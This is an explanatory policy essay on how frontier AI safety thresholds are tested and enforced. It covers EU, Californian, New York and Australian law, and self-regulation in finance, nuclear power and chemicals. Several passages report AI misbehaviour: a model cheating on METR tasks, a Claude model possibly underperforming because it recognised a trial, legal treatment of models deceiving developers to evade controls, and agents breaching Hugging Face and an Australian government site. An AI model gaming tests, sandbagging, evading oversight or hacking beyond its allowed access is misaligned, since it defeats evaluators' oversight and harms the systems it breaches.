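A common threshold also needs a common way of testing, starting with how testers elicit a model's capabilities. On The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack on a corporate network, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Unless a standard fixes the token budget and the tools, a company can keep its model below the threshold by testing it with fewer tokens or weaker tools. But a fixed budget will understate what a determined attacker could achieve with more tokens.

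Testers must also agree on which version of a model counts. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer version succeeded in six of ten when AISI tested it, according to The Decoder. For GPT-5.5, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two successes in ten, while Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports three. These differences may be due to chance, because with only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for a result of three successes runs from about 7% to 65%.

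The choice of baseline can affect whether the same model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's original baseline for the pace of research covered 2018 to 2024, while OpenAI's covers 2024 alone. If progress was already speeding up, the later baseline is higher and a new model looks less exceptional. If Anthropic's models had been improving by 8 points a year instead of 16.4, Mythos Preview would have crossed the proposed floor.

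Tests and thresholds also assume different kinds of attacker. AISI's simulations begin after the attacker has gained initial access to the network, and the model works alone. Many company thresholds concern the help a model gives people, and a model that cannot finish an attack by itself may still save a skilled intruder weeks of work. The type of attacker also affects how well safeguards work. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting customers is 90 times less effective against states than against petty criminals, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer.

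Models that cheat raise a harder problem. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring them gave 71 hours.

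If an industry standard had set a threshold at 40 hours, the same model on the same tasks would have been far below or far above it, depending on whether cheating counted as failure. Treating cheating as failure makes sense if the test is about ordinary programming, since a model that exploits a bug in the scoring has not shown that it can do the work. In a cyber test, though, finding and exploiting such a bug may be the skill that testers want to measure. A standard would need a scoring rule for each kind of test, written before anyone saw the results. Anterola and colleagues separately objected to using time horizons for the research floor because METR's set contained only a few tasks that leading models could not complete.

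A model that recognises a test can also do badly on purpose. In Anthropic's laboratory trials, Claude Opus 4 raised people's scores on weapons-related protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under a limit of 2 that the company had set in advance. Opus 4.6 then helped slightly less. The samples were small, so the drop may be noise, but Anterola and colleagues note that the newer model may have underperformed because it recognised the trial. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its analysis that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

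### Existing standards and testing guidance

Formal standards cover very little of what these thresholds address. The best-known international one, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023 and sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company can be certified as meeting it, as Anthropic was in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has procedures for assessing risk, not that it has set its thresholds at the right level. The standard contains no threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or automated research. European standards bodies have concentrated on sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices.

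The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, addresses severe risks more directly. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, issued a second draft of guidance on misuse of powerful models in January 2025. The draft covers chemical, biological and cyber threats and advises developers to assess them before release. The guidance is voluntary and lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

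The Frontier Model Forum has concentrated on severe risks from the start. Its 2025 technical reports cover thresholds, capability tests, safeguards and outside assessment, and give companies a shared vocabulary. But the Forum describes good practice for its members and does not set a score at which they must act.

For biological risks, Anterola and colleagues point to a European consortium, led by the research group FAR.AI, that is working on the missing expert estimates. For cyberattacks, AISI has already run the same simulations on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several open-weight developers. This gives outsiders comparable results across companies, which none of the formal standards provides. However, no company has agreed to treat a particular AISI result as its threshold.

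## Laws that make company safety frameworks binding

Lawmakers have not required any company to adopt an AISI result as its threshold either. The main laws on frontier models instead require a developer to write a safety framework, disclose it and follow it. These laws list the topics the framework must cover but let the developer set most of the levels. If a developer does not follow its framework, a prosecutor can act without deciding how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

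### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act also imposes duties regardless of what a company has promised. Since 2 August 2025, a company that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU has had to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting them. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory must write a framework that covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a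 model that passes the highest tier reached so far, and it may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

Several companies' own frameworks omit risks on this list. For example, OpenAI's leaves out persuasion and Anthropic's leaves out cyberattacks. The code requires signatories to cover the omitted risks somewhere, but it doesn't set where a tier begins, so two signatories can still put the same model in different tiers.

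A signatory must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report justifying its decision to release a model by the time it does so. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories must report an incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it involves a serious cybersecurity breach and ten if it involves a death.

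The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because a signatory only has to publish summaries of its framework and reports, and only where this helps to reduce the risks. Mistral has signed the code but has not published the framework it promised at Seoul, so it may have one that only officials have read.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does, and the Commission has warned that it may ask such companies for more information.

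For the first year, the Commission could not punish a breach of these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

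### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025), ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

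The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

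The second condition makes the law narrower than some company frameworks. If a criminal gang uses a model as an assistant and directs the attack throughout, the damage may not count, however large. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's cyber level both cover that kind of help.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer", as the law sets none of its own. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have made all its 2026 amendments without breaching this rule.

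### What companies must report in California

By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models, every three months unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. The office keeps these summaries confidential.

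Companies may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full text for five years. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a breach or a serious danger.

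A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents qualify only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe occurs. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which qualifies without any such harm if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

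Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty clause, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, covers only large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents and publish basic information, but they face no fine under that clause if they don't.

These fines are small compared with what a company can gain by releasing a model without safeguards. If each point in the earlier example of two developers is worth $1 billion, a company gains $1 billion this way, whatever its rival does. A $1 million fine would remove a thousandth of that gain, even if the state caught every breach. If the first company to release earns $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, less than a third of the gain. The Commission's power to take a model off the market is probably the stronger deterrent.

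California's legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, from the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department will recommend changes each year from 2027.

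In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a parallel framework such as the EU code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 allows this kind of substitution only for incident reporting, where the state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict. A company that chooses to follow the designated document violates California law if it fails to comply with it. Legislators could use the same approach to adopt an industry-wide standard, if a good one existed.

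### New York, Illinois and private verifiers

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines catastrophe using the same figures as California, as Anterola and colleagues note. Its drafters also aligned much of the rest with SB 53, including the duty to publish and follow a framework. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, whose officials will supervise these companies and read their filings.

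Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, a requirement that California dropped. An auditor can compare a company's logs and test records with its published claims. Readers of the framework cannot make this comparison, and prosecutors would need a subpoena to do so.

Two California bills deal with who would do such checking. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the state license private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report their misconduct.

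SB 813 rewards certified companies by blocking some lawsuits against them, which could backfire by lowering the legal costs of an unsafe release. If the verifier is lax, a certified company has even more reason to rush a release. Verifiers that compete for customers may be tempted to be lax, and the scheme would then depend on the state's willingness to revoke their licences.

### Australia's plan for a regulator

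On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory standards for every frontier AI company operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place through all stages of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
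- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce the duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The last duty could matter most for common safety levels, because it would let the government tighten the rules without waiting for companies to amend their frameworks. But the government has not published a bill or settled which companies the law would cover, what would count as a serious risk, how large the "significant penalties" would be or when the law would take effect.

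The plan followed a breach in which OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website. On the day the plan was announced, the government released a review of the incident and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to explore limits on how regulators can use what a company tells them about an incident or a vulnerability. Such limits would encourage companies to report early but would make some breaches harder to punish. They might be worthwhile for shortfalls that only the company can see, like those in Anthropic's 2024 review of its own policy.

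### Congress and the states

The United States has no equivalent federal law. By the end of September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and colleagues from both parties had written to Congress urging immediate regulation of large AI models and their developers (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

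The federal government has put more effort into stopping state regulation. The same release lists three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI, all of which Bonta opposed. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Later that year President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the administration would have to persuade the courts or Congress to block them.

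The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Its duties would largely remain if a federal law adopted them nationwide, but a federal law that only barred state rules would return frontier developers in the United States to voluntary promises.

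### The claim that GPT-5.3-Codex broke the law

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI released the model on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the level that calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour as well as misuse. The measures OpenAI announced, as quoted by Fortune (2026), were safety training, automated monitoring, trusted access for advanced features, and enforcement that drew on threat intelligence.

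The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no sign of the misalignment safeguards. It argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's AI safety law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had intended to require the extra safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group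 Encode disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

The critics' reading seems more natural, because OpenAI's list of requirements attaches the safeguards to High cyber ability without mentioning autonomy. But their case is hard to prove, because the framework requires these safeguards before large-scale use inside the company, and outsiders could not see how OpenAI's staff had used the model.

OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report that accompanied the model. A rule does little to constrain a launch if the company can decide on launch day what the rule means. SB 53 may give companies less room to do this, because its good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework. A court that agreed with the critics' reading could find a breach even if OpenAI had sincerely believed its own interpretation.

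No court seems to have considered the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public penalty or lawsuit over the release appears to have followed. In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, alleging that OpenAI had released Astra without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim is easier to check than the first because it concerns whether documents were published.

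### The breach that SB 53 missed

The Hugging Face breach in July was much more serious, but SB 53 did not cover it, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The breach was not covered largely because of how the law defines an incident, since nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The EU code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches does not require anyone to be hurt.

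In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted legislators to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in San Francisco on 16 November, without waiting for an amendment. His case rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), both much older than SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 known incidents. He also calls the company's safety promises deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After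 the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and new safeguards it had produced since July.

*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation, along with monitoring systems and secure testing environments. SB 53's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, 400 times as much. The more important demands are a court order changing how OpenAI works and the surrender of profits from the conduct, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

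General laws can therefore cover conduct that the specialised law leaves out, such as careless testing before a release. But they give companies less guidance, because a developer can learn little from terms like "unfair" and "nuisance" about which tests or safeguards would have been enough. In a case about harm to children, Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight, Mondaq reported. If judges grant such requests, they will set safety standards for one company at a time.

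In Europe, the Commission's powers are still new. The AI Board, which brings together the member states, met on 17 September to discuss topics including enforcement priorities and frontier capabilities. Enforcing these laws will require technical staff. Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this work, according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

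### Whether the laws reward weak promises

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that under SB 53 a company has to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The concern is that a company can avoid violations by promising little. Suppose one developer promises that jailbreaks will get past its weapons filters less than 5% of the time, and another promises only "appropriate" filters. If testers get past both developers' filters 8% of the time, only the first developer has clearly broken the law.

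Companies' behavior has roughly fit this argument. In the law's first six months, xAI removed its numerical limits and Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025, and it has kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. A company can use this arrangement to keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces.

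This does not prove that the law caused the retreat. Anthropic gave other reasons for its rewrite, and Meta and Google DeepMind also revised their frameworks in a year when models improved very quickly. But the law did not prevent these changes.

Defenders of the approach reply that disclosure raises minimum standards over time. California's legislators found that developers' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, and outsiders can at least criticise a mandatory document. A company that weakens its framework must now publicly explain the change, and its safety staff can take evidence of a breach to the attorney general. The Seoul signatories that never produced a framework faced no penalty, but SB 53 would probably not cover most of them either, because they earn too little or train smaller models.

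Audits would strengthen this reply, since they can catch a company that doesn't follow its own framework. A competent auditor might, for instance, have found much sooner that Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not cover its contractors' chats. But while audits make companies more truthful about their safeguards, they don't make the safeguards stronger, because an auditor who checks compliance with a vague promise will usually have to pass the company.

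The level rises only if someone can reject a framework as inadequate. California's SB 53 gives nobody that power, so the objection is largely right about that law. It applies less to the EU's approach, because the code requires measurable tiers for named risks, and the Act still requires companies to reduce those risks even if their tiers are too lax. But the Commission would have to be willing to tell a frontier developer that its thresholds are too high, and to defend that judgment in court.

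| Law and date in force | Scope | Duty | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code of practice:** duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the code also define measurable tiers for four risks | The AI Office, plus independent evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and possible withdrawal of the model |
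| **California SB 53:** January 2026 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the main duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Write, publish and follow a framework; report on new models and incidents | None required, but companies must disclose how far outsiders took part | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act:** January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
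| **California SB 813,** as introduced in 2025 | Developers that volunteer | Meet a licensed verifier's standards | The verifier, which the state licenses | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection |
| **Australian plan:** no date set | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia, not yet defined | Six duties, including a published framework and compliance with updated standards | Independent evaluation and a new regulator | "Significant penalties", not yet specified |

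## How self-regulation worked in finance, nuclear power and chemicals

California's SB 53 lets each AI developer write its own safety rules and leaves enforcement to the state. In some older American industries, companies have written rules together and tried to police one another. Securities brokers do so through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), nuclear power companies through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and chemical manufacturers through a programme called Responsible Care. FINRA and INPO can seriously damage a member that ignores them. Responsible Care relied for years on persuasion, and researchers have found no sign that it reduced its members' pollution on average.

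### Brokers who cannot opt out

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), every brokerage firm must join FINRA before it can trade securities, so a firm cannot leave to avoid the rules and keep trading. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

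The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry, and the SEC has final authority over FINRA's rules. A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA examines its members and can fine them, make them repay customers, suspend them or bar them permanently. Members can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

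FINRA expelled 19 firms and barred 1,102 individuals between 2020 and 2024, according to the yearly figures in its *Key Statistics*, added together. It also penalizes large firms. Its *News Releases & Statements* reports a $20 million fine on UBS Financial Services for breaking anti-money-laundering rules.

In 2025 FINRA's disciplinary actions fell by 22% to 431, while fines, repayments and surrendered gains rose by 77% to $154 million, according to a law firm's count reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026). These figures don't show how well FINRA protects investors, because fewer cases could mean better conduct or weaker policing. The analysis quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) calls the change a "significant reining-in" of enforcement, and executives at small firms complain that FINRA picks on them because they can't afford to fight back.

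The system has also failed badly. Bernie Madoff hid his fraud among thousands of other broker-dealers, as Thomas acknowledges, and FINRA created a whistleblower office only afterwards. After a pricing scandal in 1994, the SEC had to require seats for the public on governing boards. Critics also say FINRA has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects. But the SEC could order reforms when the industry's own body fell short, whereas a purely voluntary association has nobody above it with that power.

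### Nuclear plants that share a reputation

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public and regulatory backlash hurt every American nuclear operator, including those that had done nothing wrong. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) recounts how the companies realised that they were "hostages of each other", a phrase Joseph Rees used as the title of his book on the industry's response. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year.

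INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies' plants. According to industry slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, the teams look for excellence, not just compliance with regulations. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, confidentiality and the personal involvement of chief executives among the reasons the system works. Confidentiality lets a plant manager admit a weakness without it becoming public, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the grades are deserved.

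INPO could not always rely on persuasion. Some members challenged it in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. INPO can take a complaint to a company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. In one case that Trout takes from Rees, INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can revoke a plant's licence. The NRC can also read INPO's evaluations, although GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found no evidence that the NRC relied on them in place of its own inspections.

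Insurance adds a financial penalty for poor safety. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, sells policies only to INPO members, and INPO's inspections affect the premiums. As Reddy explains in a newsletter on AI liability, a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also makes every operator contribute if the damage from a major accident at any plant exceeds the private cover. Each operator therefore has a direct reason to care how the others run their reactors. Trout, who works for an AI insurer and so has an interest in the argument, concedes that Three Mile Island happened although operators already had liability insurance, but he thinks this is a reason to prefer mutual insurers to ordinary ones.

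Scholars generally regard INPO as a success, but its effect is hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that in concentrated industries almost every company joins a self-regulation programme at about the same time, so there are too few non-members for comparison. Operators had also just seen how much an accident could harm them, and regulators had become stricter, so plants might have become safer without INPO.

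A shared reputation can also encourage concealment. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed the two to settle, and the case ended abruptly. This may be why admirers of INPO rarely propose it as a replacement for government regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, but its co-chairman said the body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

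### Chemical companies without penalties

The American chemical industry turned to self-regulation after a serious accident, as the nuclear industry had after Three Mile Island. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme led its members to pollute less.

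Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. A company could satisfy the pollution-prevention code by redesigning a factory process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

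King and Lenox used a public register in which American factories must report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those firms were members, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted emissions by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

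Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace.

Neither of King and Lenox's methods showed that the programme had helped, but their finding that members improved more slowly than non-members is less certain. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That method could estimate the effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

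King and Lenox's explanation is that membership protected poor performers. Outsiders could not easily tell members apart, and after an accident a company could cite the codes it had signed as evidence that it had not been negligent. Dirty companies therefore had the most to gain from joining, and once public pressure eased they had less reason to clean up. They contrast this with fishing, where overfishing directly hurts the fishermen. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through public opinion, which its trade association can try to change without reducing the pollution.

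Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other chemical companies after a major crisis in the industry, and that this harm fell once Responsible Care began. The programme may therefore have protected its members' reputations even though it did not make them cleaner.

### Later studies and outside certification

The trade association replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Later research can be used to test both the original finding and this reply.

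Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to join by using factors that affect a firm's decision but should not affect pollution at a particular plant, such as regulatory pressure on the firm's other plants. Their working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and finds that, on average, members did not reduce pollution per employee relative to comparable non-members. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9% relative to non-members', which would cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

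The results for accidents differed from those for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while most emissions do neither. Voluntary codes seem to work better when companies already have their own reasons to follow them.

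From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to obtain outside certification, which should have fixed much of what King and Lenox criticised. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Certification may have changed little because a company can have excellent procedures and undemanding goals. A certificate for an AI developer's management system has the same limitation.

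The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It doesn't compare them with non-members, and King and Lenox had found improvement across the whole industry, so the figure doesn't show whether the program caused the cut.

### Which conditions AI developers meet

King and Lenox themselves compared chemicals with nuclear power. INPO had fewer members, regulation had reduced competition between them, and the NRC could punish a company that ignored its peers. INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need explicit penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to catch a company that shirks and have no commercial reason to punish it.

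| Condition | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalties** | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Peer pressure, higher premiums and referral to the NRC | Expulsion on paper | None from the industry's own association |
| **Outside inspection** | FINRA's examiners | Peer teams, with separate NRC inspections | None required for the original codes | Some outside testing, usually with the developer's consent |
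| **Regulator in reserve** | The SEC | The NRC | Environmental regulators, with no role in enforcing the codes | The European Commission and some American states |
| **Number of members** | More than 3,000 | A few dozen | 130 to 160 in the 1990s | Perhaps a dozen |
| **Shared reputation** | Probably weak among so many firms | Strong | Strong | Partial |

AI developers clearly meet the condition of small numbers. Thomas expects a self-regulatory body for AI to have about a dozen members, which would make it far easier to supervise than FINRA. But each member would have great political influence, and expelling one would disrupt the market much more than expelling a small broker.

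AI developers also share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website, Australia proposed rules for every frontier developer. But a shared risk does not by itself make a company careful, as the earlier example of two developers shows. An AI company can also win customers from a rival after an accident, which a nuclear operator with its own service area could hardly do.

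This difference in competition makes INPO a weaker precedent for AI than its reputation suggests. FINRA's members compete fiercely and still follow common rules, but the law requires them to join and protects their cooperation from antitrust suits. Thomas notes that every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in April 2026, but the Forum has no such legal authority and its members can leave. If they agreed to punish one company, they could face an antitrust case. The same risk limited the chemical association's penalties. Trout thinks the Forum could be the beginning of an INPO for AI, but with "a very long way to go".

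The lack of outside inspection in AI is a smaller gap than it was. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted independent testing of frontier models before release, and their companies are planning a standards body modeled on FINRA. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI systems in use, rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest of four arrangements, because three of the safeguards it examines need a trusted outsider to confirm that they work. It leaves open whether an industry body with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do better. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about voluntary bodies, based on evidence from aviation and nuclear power, though they also address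 some of their recommendations to national regulators.

Inspectors also need data they can compare across companies. King and Lenox could show Responsible Care's poor results because the law required thousands of factories to report their emissions in a common form. Nobody could repeat their study on AI developers, because they publish results from different tests, redact much of the evidence and have no common unit of risk.

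The threat of government intervention if self-regulation fails is strongest in Europe, where the Commission can take a model off the market. The United States has no federal AI regulator comparable to the SEC or the NRC. Axios reported that the Trump administration publicly resisted creating one, even though fears of cyberattacks had twice that summer led it to improvise regulation, first over models from Anthropic and then over models from OpenAI. Such interventions may frighten developers into cooperating for a while. But according to research that Trout cites, self-regulation in the nuclear industry has depended on a continuing threat of stricter rules. AI developers would likewise need to believe that the threat will last beyond the latest incident.

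## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to found a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI. They have modelled it on FINRA, but no government agency would oversee it. They first hoped for federal oversight, but went ahead without it when a White House plan stalled. In early December 2026 the body was still only a plan. By then the three companies had also promised the White House to hire outside auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

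### From a forum to a regulator

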